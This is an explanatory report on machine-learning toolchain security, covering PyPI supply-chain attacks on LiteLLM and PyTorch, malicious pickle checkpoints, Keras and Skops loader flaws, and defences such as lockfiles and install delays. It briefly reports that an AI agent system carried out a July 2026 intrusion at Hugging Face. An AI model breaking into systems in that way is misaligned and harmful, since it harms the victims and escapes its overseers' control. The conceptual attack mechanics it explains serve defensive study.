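# Security of the machine learning toolchain: libraries, notebooks, storage, cloud platforms and monitoring

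## What does the machine learning toolchain consist of, and what is it worth to an attacker?

The machine learning toolchain is the software and services that people use to build, train, store, deploy and monitor models. It includes programming libraries, the notebooks and editors where researchers write code, shared file systems, clusters of machines, cloud accounts, websites that distribute models, and the programs that answer users' requests and keep logs. Much of it is open-source software that strangers write and maintain. The toolchain therefore has a wide attack surface, meaning that an attacker could try to get in at many points.

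*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examines the dependencies of a reference stack assembled from 48 open-source projects with documented production use, covering everything from data collection to serving. A dependency is a package that another piece of software needs. The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. With transitive dependencies (dependencies of dependencies) included, the stack comes to 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. For every line that someone chose to include, dependencies brought in nearly four more. Few teams would run all 48 projects, but the count for each project is, if anything, low, because the study did not trace dependencies past the first level for C and C++ components.

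ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), a threat survey by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, treats machine learning tools as assets to protect in their own right, under the category "Environment/Tools". The category has entries for cloud platforms, distributed file systems, development environments, libraries, machine learning platforms and monitoring tools. The list is dated. It has no entry for package registries, model hubs or build pipelines, and it links distributed file systems only to data intake, although training runs also write their results there.

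### Ten people and one model

A team of ten at an insurance company might want a model that drafts replies to claimants. They would download an open model, fine-tune it (train it further) on several years of the company's claims letters, which are full of bank details and medical histories, and run the result as an internal service.

They start by installing libraries from a package registry, a public store of packages such as PyPI for Python. One command fetches transformers, a popular library for loading language models, and every package it depends on. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2025), in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, counted 305 direct and transitive dependencies for transformers, against 14 for requests, a package that many Python projects use. All of that code runs with the rights of the person who typed the command, whose laptop holds credentials (the passwords,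 keys and tokens that prove an identity to a system). In November 2026 an attacker published two versions of Microsoft's official agent-framework package containing a credential stealer. It copied the credential files of the Azure cloud tools, Git, Docker and Hugging Face, among others, as Help Net Security reported in *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026). A member of the claims team would have much the same files on their laptop. This was a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victim through software or a service that the victim trusts and uses.

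The researchers work in notebooks, interactive documents whose code runs on a connected server. Pasting a password into a notebook is convenient. In *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins describes attacks that an IBM team carried out on clients who had hired it to test their defences. In one scenario, the attacker takes over a data scientist's workstation, opens a notebook, and finds the plain-text login for MLflow, a server that records training runs and stores the resulting models. The attacker can then use that login to download the models. Moving from one compromised system to others in this way, usually with credentials found on the first, is called lateral movement.

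The open model comes from a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where people publish and download models and datasets. The download is a checkpoint, a file that holds the model's weights at some point in training. Some models include code that runs during loading. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examined this practice across five model-sharing platforms. Even without such code, deserialisation (turning a stored file back into objects in a program's memory) can run commands if the file format permits it.

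The claims letters and the checkpoints from each training run are kept on shared storage. Someone who alters a letter or checkpoint there may leave no visible trace unless the team keeps provenance, which is a verifiable record of where a file came from and how it was made.

Training happens on a cluster, a group of machines that software such as Kubernetes manages as one. Each job runs in a container, a packaged program that is partly isolated from others but shares the host's operating system kernel. The job carries the credentials it needs to read the letters, write checkpoints and report its progress. Hawkins found that environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, often include logins to other training systems or to the company's central data stores.

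The cloud account above the cluster can create, copy or delete nearly everything the team has. The team also has a build pipeline (CI/CD), which automatically tests, packages and publishes its software whenever the code changes. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a single pipeline may hold credentials for package, model and container registries as well as production clusters. Some pipelines can also get new access tokens from the cloud provider. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that such a build system "is itself a credential", so replacing the stored passwords after a theft fixes only part of the problem.

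Once the model works, the team puts it behind serving software, which listens on the network for requests. The main danger here is remote code execution, where a flaw lets an outsider run commands of their choice on someone else's machine. Known vulnerabilities have a public identifier (CVE) and often a severity score from 0 to 10 (CVSS). *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) cites CVE-2023-29374, a flaw in LangChain, a framework that connects language models to other software. The flaw let attackers run arbitrary code through a component meant for arithmetic.

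Finally, monitoring tools collect telemetry, the records that systems produce about their activity, such as logs, process events and network flows. The claims team's telemetry includes prompts and replies, which again contain medical histories, and sometimes a secret logged by accident. The company behind LiteLLM, a gateway that passes applications' requests to various AI providers, believes that an intruder stole its engineers' GitHub tokens from such logs in October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

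| Component | What it can read | What it can change | Whom the team must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry packages | Whatever the installing user can read, credential files included | That user's files; the memory of the running program | Hundreds of maintainers and the registry |
| Notebook or editor | Code, samples of data, pasted passwords | Training code; files on the connected server | Extension authors; colleagues who share notebooks |
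| Model hub | Any private models the team uploads | The files the team downloads next | The uploader and the hub's staff |
| Shared storage | Claims letters, checkpoints | The same | Administrators and everyone with a key |
| Training cluster | Data, weights, environment variables | Checkpoints; other jobs, if isolation fails | Authors of container images; everyone who can submit a job |
| Build pipeline | Source code, publishing keys | Every package and image it releases | Authors of its build steps; whoever can approve a change |
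| Cloud account | Nearly everything above | Nearly everything above, including permissions | The provider and every administrator |
| Serving software | Users' requests, weights, provider keys | The replies | Its authors; everyone who can reach it on the network |
| Monitoring | Logs, prompts, replies, stray secrets | Alerts and the record of events | The vendor and everyone with a login |

Almost every row contains a credential for some other row, so an attacker can start wherever the team is weakest.

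### What an attacker gains

Attackers most often steal secrets, such as keys and other credentials, because these are quick to copy and give access to other systems. In March 2026 criminals published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that sits between applications and AI providers. Researchers at the security company Sonatype explained in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) that such a package often has access to the keys for all of those providers, so an attacker can steal them without breaking into any provider. The security firm Hudson Rock later analysed a 153-gigabyte archive from that theft and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. Removing the malicious package does not disable credentials that have already been copied. The security company CloudSEK warned in Business Standard's *Hackers target AI supply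 chains as stolen tokens fuel new cyber threat* that these can stay usable for weeks or months.

Model weights are also worth stealing. According to Hawkins, a thief can use them to build a competing product, study the model to find inputs that evade it (useful against a fraud detector), or add hidden behaviour and pass on the altered copy. Theft could be worse for the claims team, because attackers can sometimes recover pieces of a model's training data, and this team's training data are people's medical histories.

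Attackers can sell stolen computing power. Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, told Business Standard about what it calls token jacking, in which thieves take long-lived keys for AI services and resell the access through intermediaries at a steep discount. Some companies lost millions of dollars in charges before they noticed. An attacker may not need a key. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) points out that if an inference server (the program that runs a model and returns its answers) has no authentication, any visitor can use its expensive processors and may be able to copy or corrupt the models.

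An attacker might also want to influence the model, for example by making the claims model recommend payment whenever a letter contains a certain phrase. Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, argue that attackers are shifting from conventional goals, such as gaining privileges on a network, to manipulating what AI systems produce by slowing them down, flooding them with false alarms or making them less accurate. The evidence for a shift is thin, because their examples come largely from academic work and proofs of concept, and the LiteLLM and Microsoft attackers of 2026 went after credentials. More convincingly, they argue that an attacker who already has access to the machine can skip the mathematics of fooling a model from outside and change the model itself or, as Gao and colleagues show, the library code around it.

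Finally, an attacker can gain lasting access to the victim's systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* reports that the March version of the LiteLLM malware tried to spread across Kubernetes clusters and installed a backdoor as a permanent system service. A credential that the victim forgets to revoke also gives lasting access, with less effort. Aqua, the maker of the security scanner Trivy, replaced its secrets after a break-in that it disclosed on 1 March 2026, but it did so over several days. The company thinks the attacker may have used a token that still worked to steal the new secrets as they were issued. A second attack followed on 19 March.

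### Who attacks

ENISA's list of attackers includes criminals, states, insiders, terrorists, activists, competitors and unskilled people using scripts written by others. Most of the attackers in the cases above are criminals. TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack on LiteLLM, became prominent in late 2025 and also attacked Trivy and several other developer tools. These categories can overlap, though. Researchers at the security company Aikido found that TeamPCP also deployed a program to wipe machines located in Iran, which suggests a motive other than money.

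According to ENISA, states look for weaknesses in AI systems to harm another country or gather intelligence. They have reason to want weights and private data, and they can wait a long time to get them. Insiders already hold the credentials that other attackers have to steal. Gao and colleagues mention that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for sabotaging an AI project. ENISA also counts careless insiders, which would include a member of the claims team who overwrites the wrong dataset by mistake.

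In 2020 ENISA had no entry for autonomous AI agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July 2026 intrusion that an AI agent system ran from start to finish. OpenAI then said that its own models were responsible, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

### How these environments differ from ordinary software

Every software company installs packages from strangers. Machine learning teams have longer dependency lists, and they also download models and datasets, often trying several in a day. Gao and colleagues note that developers often hard-code the setting that allows a downloaded model's own code to run, so that nobody has to decide each time whether to allow it.

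Many of the files also combine data with program code. A checkpoint saved in Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, can contain commands that run when someone loads it. Researchers found more than a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024, and according to Smith and Ingram, such models were still appearing there a year later.

Training jobs run for a long time and need wide permissions throughout. Paulsen advises letting build credentials expire within the hour, but a job that writes checkpoints for a week needs access for a week, and the easy way to provide it is a key that does not expire.

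Research habits make all of this worse. Smith and Ingram think the field cares mostly about getting models to perform well. An executive at Unit 42 told Business Standard that organisations may give developer accounts high spending limits and broad permissions to encourage experiments. Much of the serving and tracking software is young and changes quickly, and *Securing the AI Agent* adds that people often run it outside hardened production systems.

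As a rough test of whether people in machine learning care less about security than other programmers do, Gao and colleagues compared deep learning projects with Linux projects. They collected 549,635 issues and pull requests, the threads in which contributors report problems and propose changes, from the 50 most popular projects under GitHub's deep learning topic. They used language models to flag threads that mentioned a known safeguard against supply-chain attacks. Two researchers checked a sample of 200 by hand, and by their labels the method caught 97.8% of the relevant threads, while 78.9% of the threads it flagged were relevant. The team applied the same procedure to 302,033 threads from the 50 most popular Linux projects.

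Security threads made up a similar share of the total in both groups, in the low single digits for most projects. The share was 1.40% for PyTorch and 1.83% for TensorFlow, the two best-known training frameworks. Among the Linux projects, it was 1.70% for the code editor Atom and 2.78% for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers.

This is a crude measure. A beginners' course on AI tops one list and a reference guide to Linux commands tops the other, and neither is known for strong security. Many of the flagged threads were also unrelated to attackers, because contributors wanted to fix the versions of their dependencies to keep results reproducible. Stronger measures got little attention. Only 6 of the 50 machine learning projects had ten or more threads about isolating code, while 21 had that many about fixing versions. Public projects on GitHub may also be a poor guide to how a private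 team like the one at the insurer behaves.

Still, Gao and colleagues found that machine learning projects give security ordinary attention but are more exposed through their dependencies, since none of the Python packages from the Linux projects had more than 150. This evidence does not support the charge that machine learning projects are especially careless. Some maintainers also resist security changes. PyTorch's maintainers accepted 64% of the security-related changes they had closed, while most machine learning projects accepted between 75% and 90%. Two of the changes PyTorch rejected would have dropped optional dependencies to reduce the risk of a supply-chain attack, and a maintainer replied that he was not sure of the value.

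## How does a malicious software package reach a machine learning team?

When a member of the claims team installs transformers, the installer (usually pip, or the newer uv) looks up the name on PyPI and picks the newest version that fits any limits the team has set. It reads the list of packages that version needs, repeats these steps for each one, and unpacks everything into a folder that Python loads code from.

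A malicious package can run its code during or after installation. If the package arrives as source code, the installer runs the package's own build script. If it arrives prebuilt, the installer only unpacks it, and the code runs later, when a program imports (loads) the package or, with a trick described below, whenever Python starts. In each case the code runs with the user's permissions, so it can open any file the user can open and send the contents anywhere the network allows.

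### Fake packages

The easiest attack is to publish a new package and wait for someone to install it by mistake. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), people create 700 to 800 projects on PyPI every day, and most malware there arrives as a new project. It is often a typosquat, a package whose name closely resembles that of a popular one. A researcher who mistypes `transformers` installs whatever package someone has registered under that misspelling.

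Coding assistants make a similar attack possible without a typing error. Language models sometimes write code that imports a nonexistent package with a plausible name. An attacker who finds a name that models repeatedly generate can register it and publish malware under it, which security researchers call slopsquatting. The victim has little reason to be suspicious because the name in the install command matches the name in the code. If the assistant is allowed to install packages by itself, it may install the malware without anyone checking the name.

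Dependency confusion exploits an installer's ability to draw on more than one registry. In December 2022, PyTorch offered nightly builds, which are test versions made every day, from its own package index. These builds needed a package called torchtriton from the same index. Someone uploaded a different package with that name to PyPI. According to PyTorch's statement, PyPI took precedence over the other index, so pip installed the PyPI package even for people who had typed everything correctly.

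Anyone who used pip to install the PyTorch nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December received the malicious package. It collected environment variables, Git settings, SSH keys (which log a user in to other machines) and the first 1,000 files in the user's home folder, leaving out files of 99,999 bytes or more. It sent this data out in encrypted DNS queries, which computers normally use to look up internet addresses. The malware ran only when a program imported triton, which PyTorch did not do by default, and users of the stable release were unaffected. PyTorch switched to a dependency called pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package on PyPI so that nobody could repeat the attack. According to the cloud security company Wiz (2022), the uploader later denied malicious intent and said that they had deleted the data. Victims could not check this, so they still had to replace their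 keys.

### Real packages with malware inside

An attacker can take over a package that people already use, and then typing its name correctly offers no protection. One way is to steal a maintainer's login. PyPI has required a second login factor for publishing since the beginning of 2024, but many maintainers use one-time codes from an app. A fake login page can capture such a code and immediately pass it to the real site. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook (2026) describes how attackers did this to a maintainer of num2words, a package that converts numbers to words. They logged in, created publishing tokens and uploaded two malicious releases. PyPI recommends hardware keys, which resist this kind of phishing.

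Attackers can also target the build pipeline. In December 2024, PyPI analysed such an attack on Ultralytics, a popular library for recognising objects in images. The attackers proposed a code change from a branch whose name contained commands. The project's pipeline inserted the name into a script, which ran the commands, and the next releases carried a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. Ultralytics had already adopted short-lived publishing credentials, but an old PyPI token still worked. After the maintainers removed the first two malicious versions, the attackers used the token to publish two more.

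### LiteLLM in March 2026

The first attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, which scans software for known vulnerabilities. Trivy's maker, Aqua, replaced its credentials after a break-in it disclosed on 1 March, but it did not cancel all the old ones at the same time, which may have let the intruder copy the new ones.

On 19 March TeamPCP used one of Aqua's automated accounts to publish a malicious version of Trivy. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the group also altered 75 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action, a ready-made step that runs the scanner in other projects' pipelines. A tag is a label that its owner can move from one piece of code to another, so projects that had chosen an old, well-tested version by its tag got the attackers' code instead.

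LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy as a security check without pinning it to a specific version. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) names two further causes. Every step of the pipeline shared one environment, and its variables included credentials for publishing to PyPI and container registries that did not expire. Trivy could therefore read these credentials, although it did not need them to scan for vulnerabilities.

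At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers bypassed the official release process and uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, followed soon afterwards by 1.82.8. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so inspecting it would have revealed nothing. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) places the malicious code in 1.82.7 in the file that runs the gateway, so it ran only when a program loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 contained the same code and added a startup file, litellm_init.pth.

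Whenever Python starts, it reads every .pth file in its package folder. Packages can use these files to list extra folders where Python should look for code. But Python also executes any line that begins with the word "import", and that line can run any other code. Malicious code in a .pth file installed with LiteLLM therefore runs whenever the user starts Python, even if they never import LiteLLM.

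The startup file also exposed the attack, because the malware started a second Python process, which read the file and started a third, and so on. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* recounts that Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch, found his machine out of memory shortly after Python started and traced the problem to the file. Without this bug, the malware might have stayed hidden for longer.

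LiteLLM and PyPI disagree about how long the malware was available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with the first report of a problem coming after 1 hour and 19 minutes. PyPI's figure fits the number of downloads better. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute, or about 68,000 in 40 minutes, but the malicious versions were downloaded over 119,000 times. PyPI infers from the longer period that 40–50% of installations didn't specify a version and took the newest. Many of these would have been automated builds, so the number of people affected is smaller than the number of downloads.

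Some victims had installed LiteLLM only as a transitive dependency of another package, such as a framework for AI agents. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected because its developers had pinned the version of every package in it.

### LiteLLM in October 2026

LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline after March. According to *LiteLLM*, a report in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, the developers moved releases to a private repository, signed their container images and stopped keeping a permanent PyPI password. Only one account, tied to one laptop in the office, could publish. On 21 October an attacker nevertheless published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

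LiteLLM's final analysis, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), attributes the attack to a leaked key. On 27 May someone committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental service. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key. The company had first suspected that the attacker found its engineers' GitHub tokens in logs, as Help Net Security reported at the time, but it has since said that parts of its early account were wrong.

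The Agent Platform proposed code changes on GitHub using a token that belonged to the organisation's owner and carried all of the owner's rights. On 10 October, four and a half months after the leak, the attacker used the master key to get into the platform and take the token, which gave them control of all of LiteLLM's repositories. They used it to run pipeline jobs that stole similar tokens from two engineers.

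Earlier in the week of the attack, the team had relaxed the office laptop rule, which might otherwise have stopped the attacker. The team wanted to ship bug fixes to customers daily, so it let any two engineers trigger and approve a release. The attacker had the tokens to act as both engineers. They turned off the protection on the release branch and changed the release process to take its source code from an account called Berri-AI, which differed from the real BerriAI only by a hyphen. They then deleted the pipeline's logs.

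LiteLLM's own pipeline therefore built, signed and published the malware. The signature was genuine, but it showed only that the file came from that pipeline. A signed build record also names the source repository, so it could have revealed the extra hyphen to anyone who checked.

The reforms closed the route that attackers had used in March. There was no permanent PyPI password left for a compromised scanner to steal, so the attacker had to take over the whole release pipeline instead of just uploading a file. That was still possible. On the day of the attack, the company wrote that the attacker had needed to defeat several independent controls. These controls were not very independent, because one token with the owner's rights, which the developers had left in an experimental side project, was enough to get past them all.

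Several security companies detected the malware within six minutes of publication, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026). PyPI quarantined it after about an hour and 40 minutes, and container images tagged "latest" contained the malicious build for almost an hour longer. Most of the exposure in October therefore came after detection.

There were about 49,000 downloads from PyPI. The security company Socket put LiteLLM's usual rate at about 23 million downloads a week, or 2,300 a minute. This suggests that roughly a fifth of installations took the newest version, compared with nearly half in March. More users may have learned to pin their versions or wait before updating. The comparison is rough because the two counts come from different sources.

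The October release installed two kinds of startup hook, a .pth file and a file called sitecustomize.py, which Python also loads automatically and which administrators normally use for local settings. Running pip to check for the bad version would therefore start Python and the malware with it. LiteLLM advised people to delete the files from the command line before running Python, and preferably to rebuild the environment from scratch. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could use, so a team that waited until the next morning to replace its keys would have been too late.

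### The odds for a team with 300 dependencies

Suppose a team has 300 dependencies, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being compromised in any year. The chance that at least one is compromised that year is 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26%. With 14 dependencies, the number Gao and colleagues counted for requests, it would be about 1.4%.

The 0.1% rate is only an illustration, and the formula wrongly assumes that compromises are independent. Attackers who compromised Trivy used what they stole to compromise LiteLLM, and PyPI describes a cycle in which malware steals publishing tokens from developers' machines and uses them to infect more packages. If attacks cluster like this, a year without any compromise is more likely than the formula implies, but several compromises can also happen at once.

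A compromised dependency harms the team only if someone installs the bad version while it is available, so how often a team installs new code matters at least as much as how many packages it has. If a malicious release stays up for two and a half hours, a team that updates its packages once a week at a random time has a 1.5% chance of updating in that period. This reduces its yearly chance of harm from 26% to about 0.4%. A build server that fetches the newest version of every package each hour would install every such release.

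Cutting dependencies still helps. In May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages, including the official Python package of the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM can pass requests to Mistral's models, but its developers reported no exposure, because they had written their own web requests and never installed Mistral's package.

### Which controls would have worked

| Control | torchtriton, 2022 | LiteLLM, March 2026 | LiteLLM, October 2026 |
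|---|---|---|---|
| Lockfile with hashes, made before the attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three-day wait before installing | Only at first | Yes | Yes for PyPI, no for container images |
| Reviewed mirror as the only source | Yes, if the review caught it | Yes, if the review took a few hours | The same |
| Trusted Publishing by the maintainers | No | It would have left no lasting PyPI token to steal | No, already in use |
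| PyPI's limit on old releases | No | No | No |

Pinning means requesting one exact version of a package. A version number alone is a weak pin because one release can contain several files, and maintainers may add more later, for example to support a new version of Python. Adding a hash, a fingerprint computed from a file's contents, solves this because the installer rejects any file whose hash doesn't match. A lockfile records the exact version and hashes of every package the team uses, including transitive dependencies. PyPI warns that the widely used command `pip freeze` does not produce a lockfile, since it records only names and versions.

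For a working project, locking packages by hash is the strongest of the controls, because an attacker cannot change what the team already has. It gives no protection on the day the team creates or updates the lockfile. If someone at the insurer had updated theirs on the morning of 24 March, the lockfile would have recorded the malicious version and its hash, and every machine would have installed that version until somebody noticed. The team also has to lock the tools in its build pipeline. PyPI advises maintainers to identify each build step by a commit hash rather than a tag, because an attacker can move a tag to other code, as TeamPCP did with Trivy's.

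A waiting period covers the gap that lockfiles leave. The team sets its installer to ignore any release younger than, say, three days. The installer uv already had such a setting in March 2026, and PyPI announced one for pip the following month. Both LiteLLM attacks ended within three hours, and telnyx, another package that the March attackers poisoned, was in quarantine after 3 hours and 42 minutes, so a one-day wait would have been enough for all of them. Torchtriton's malicious copy circulated for about five days, so a three-day wait would have protected people only until the package was three days old. Someone who plants a typosquat or an invented name can also outlast the wait by leaving the package there for a month.

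Waiting may work only as long as other people do not wait. McMahon, for example, found the March malware by falling victim to it. The October case is more reassuring because security companies that scan new releases found the problem in minutes, and they have no reason to wait even if everyone else does. Waiting will help less against malware that scanners miss and that does nothing noticeable in its first week.

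With a private mirror, a company keeps its own copies of approved packages, and its machines install from nowhere else. A mirror that copies every new release automatically offers little protection, so someone has to decide what goes in, which is a lot of work for a team of ten with several hundred dependencies. The machines must also be unable to fall back on PyPI. The torchtriton attack worked because PyTorch's users had a trustworthy index and PyPI side by side.

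The claims team cannot implement the remaining two controls itself. Trusted Publishing replaces a maintainer's permanent PyPI password with a short-lived credential that the build pipeline requests for each release. A thief has to use the credential quickly, and nobody has to remember to cancel it. Trusted Publishing also lets users see when a release did not come through the usual pipeline. It fails if the old password remains valid, as happened at Ultralytics, or if the attacker controls the pipeline, as at LiteLLM in October. PyPI suggests requiring a person to approve each release, which helps as long as the same thief cannot also steal the approvers' tokens.

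Since July 2026, PyPI has refused new files for any release more than 14 days old. Before then, an attacker with a stolen token could add a malicious file to a version that people had trusted for years, and users who had pinned only the version number might receive it. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) says that nobody is known to have done this. A contributor to the discussion *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* supported the limit because not all users have hashes and lockfiles. The limit disrupts few projects, since only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added support for Python 3.14 to a release more than two weeks old. PyPI asks users not to rely on the limit yet, because it has not settled the exact rules. The limit also does not affect new releases, which both LiteLLM attacks used.

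### Waiting for safety and patching in time

A team that waits to see whether a new release is harmless also goes without the fixes in it. This is risky because attackers read security notices, and they exploited a flaw in the notebook software marimo very soon after it was disclosed.

After the March attack, LiteLLM's developers recommended pinning to a known safe version such as 1.82.6. That version contained no malware, but it had a serious flaw in the code that checks users' keys. LiteLLM later disclosed that the flaw affected every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. A team that followed the advice in March and didn't upgrade again was running a vulnerable gateway.

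Delaying updates can also delay ordinary bug fixes. FutureSearch (2026), where McMahon had found the malware, got into the habit of staying a release or two behind on LiteLLM, partly because of that experience. It later had a billing bug in production. The fix had been available for three weeks in a version the team had not looked at.

The usual answer is to delay ordinary updates but install updates that fix a known vulnerability at once. Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports that Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, now does this by default, with a three-day wait. Renovate, a similar tool, also exempts security updates. The exemption should depend on a published vulnerability notice and never on the release's own description, since an attacker can call anything an urgent fix. For the claims team, this means a lockfile, a wait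 of about three days, and one named person who reads the notices and can override the wait for a single version of a single package.

This works only if users hear of a flaw before attackers can exploit it. LiteLLM argues that that is now less likely because AI agents can turn a published fix into a working attack before most users have upgraded. The company therefore plans to give fixes for the most serious flaws to organisations on a private registry first and publish them later. Those organisations gain time to upgrade, but users of the public version stay vulnerable in the meantime without knowing it.

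## Can opening a downloaded model or dataset run an attacker's code?

A lockfile covers the packages the claims team installs, but not the open model it downloads. That download is usually a folder holding the weights, a few configuration files and sometimes Python code. Opening any of these can run an attacker's commands if the software allows it. Datasets carry the same risk when they come with a loading script or use an unsafe file format. A malicious dataset played a part in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face.

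### Why a model file can be a program

A pickle file holds the steps for rebuilding an object, and a small interpreter in Python carries them out one at a time. The interpreter keeps its working values on a stack, a pile where steps add or remove items at the top. Most steps only add a number or make a list. But models contain objects whose types are defined by a library such as PyTorch, and rebuilding one of those means calling the library's own code. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall* that pickle therefore has one instruction that imports a function by name and another that calls it with whatever arguments are on the stack. Both instructions also work with functions that have nothing to do with models.

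A harmless file could contain these steps:

1. Import Python's built-in function `print` and put it on the stack.
2. Put the text "hello" on the stack as its argument.
3. Call the function and put the result on the stack.
4. Stop, and return whatever is on top.

Loading this file prints "hello" on the screen. The file contains no model, but the call to `print` runs before the loading program can detect that. An attacker would replace `print` with a function that runs system commands, and could include a working model so that the victim notices nothing.

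People have warned about pickle's security risks since at least 2011, yet it is still common, partly because PyTorch's usual checkpoint is a pickle inside a container file. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickles in 44.9% of them. Repositories that offered only pickles had more than 400 million downloads a month. Even when a developer releases a model in a safer format, as Meta did with Llama 4, people who fine-tune and republish it sometimes add a pickle of their training settings.

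### What the other formats allow

| Format | What it holds | Can it run code? | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Steps for rebuilding any Python object | Yes, by design | Nothing, hence its popularity |
| PyTorch's weights-only mode | A pickle, but the loader permits only a short list of functions | Only through flaws in the loader | Some harmless models; the architecture comes separately |
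| Safetensors | Weights and some text metadata | No known way in the format itself | Architecture and settings come separately |
| Keras archive | A text description of the model, plus weights | Yes with safe mode off; through flaws with it on | Custom code, with safe mode on |
| ONNX | Weights and operations from a fixed list | Unlikely, unless the user adds extensions | Much of the ability to train; some model types |
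| TensorFlow SavedModel | Weights and a graph of TensorFlow operations | Yes, by design | Nothing |

A model in TensorFlow's SavedModel format can do harm after it has loaded. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) cites an attack that uses ordinary TensorFlow operations to open files and send messages over the network while the model is answering a request. TensorFlow's developers acknowledge that loading an untrusted SavedModel is insecure.

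PyTorch has used weights-only mode by default since version 2.6. It blocks the attack described above, but it also blocks harmless models that need a function outside its list of allowed functions. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickles, and 15.4% contained a model that the mode would block. The maintainers of flair, a library for analysing text, switched the mode off so that their models would load, and people who use flair may never learn that this protection is gone.

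The mode has also had flaws. In April 2025, the security researcher Ji'an Zhou showed that a model could run commands even with the mode on, although PyTorch's documentation had called it safe, according to the advisory in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates the flaw 9.3 for severity and lists PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier as affected. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes another flaw, which let a crafted checkpoint corrupt the program's memory and might have let it run code. PyTorch fixed that flaw in version 2.10.0. A list of permitted functions does not protect against a bug in the interpreter that reads the list. *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) describes a memory flaw that also bypasses the mode and may be the same one.

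Safetensors has a better record. Independent auditors have reviewed it, and Kellas and colleagues knew of no dangerous operation in it. The loader does little more than copy numbers into memory, which leaves less room for mistakes. The flaws that have affected safetensors users were in the software around it.

### Six flaws in tools advertised as safe

Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, and Skops, which saves models made with the scikit-learn library, both describe a model in JSON, a text format for structured data. Both advertise protection against malicious files. Digregorio and colleagues read both libraries' source code and found six previously unknown ways to run code when someone loads a model, with severity scores from 7.3 to 8.7.

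A Keras archive contains a description that lists the model's layers by name, and Keras looks up each name to build the layer. The known danger was the Lambda layer, which can hold any Python code, and Keras's "safe mode" refuses to load such code. Digregorio and colleagues found that the description could also name functions from unrelated Python modules as layers, including one that starts other programs. Keras 3.9 limited the names to trusted modules, mostly its own.

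They then attacked the repaired version using Keras's own functions. A Lambda layer can refer to an existing function instead of carrying its own code, and one internal Keras function switches safe mode off. Their model called that function, then loaded a second model without restrictions. Keras's developers responded with stricter checks and a list of forbidden internal functions.

The remaining Keras flaw took no ingenuity to exploit, because Keras ignored safe mode without a warning when someone loaded a file in the older HDF5 format. Google's security team, which handles reports for Keras, declined to fix this and told the researchers that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". It added that Keras's developers might disagree. The developers did, and they applied safe mode to the older format in version 3.11.3. Users can therefore expect patches for individual holes,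 but the security team does not believe that the feature can be made reliable. Many users also lack the patches. After the release of Keras 3.9, versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most of the newer ones.

Skops lists the types it does not trust in a file and asks the user to approve them. In two of its three flaws, the name the user approved differed from what Skops used during loading, so a user could approve a plain integer and get an attacker's function. The third flaw was in the feature that writes a model's documentation page. If the model file was not a ZIP archive, Skops opened it with joblib, which relies on pickle, whatever the file's extension. The maintainers fixed all three flaws in versions 0.12.0 and 0.13.0.

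JSON cannot run code by itself, but Keras and Skops turn names in the JSON into function calls, which is also what makes pickle dangerous.

Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their exploits to Hugging Face, with its permission, several weeks after the flaws had become public. The site runs four scanners and shows the most severe verdict. It labelled three of the six exploits "Unsafe", though six are too few to estimate a detection rate. It never reached a verdict on the Keras exploit that reused internal functions, because one scanner stayed in the queue. It labelled two Skops exploits "Safe" even though none of the scanners could read Skops files, because some reported this as "No issue". One scanner detected a malicious pickle when its name ended in .pkl but not when it ended in .skops. The site also labelled Keras models with a harmless Lambda layer "Unsafe".

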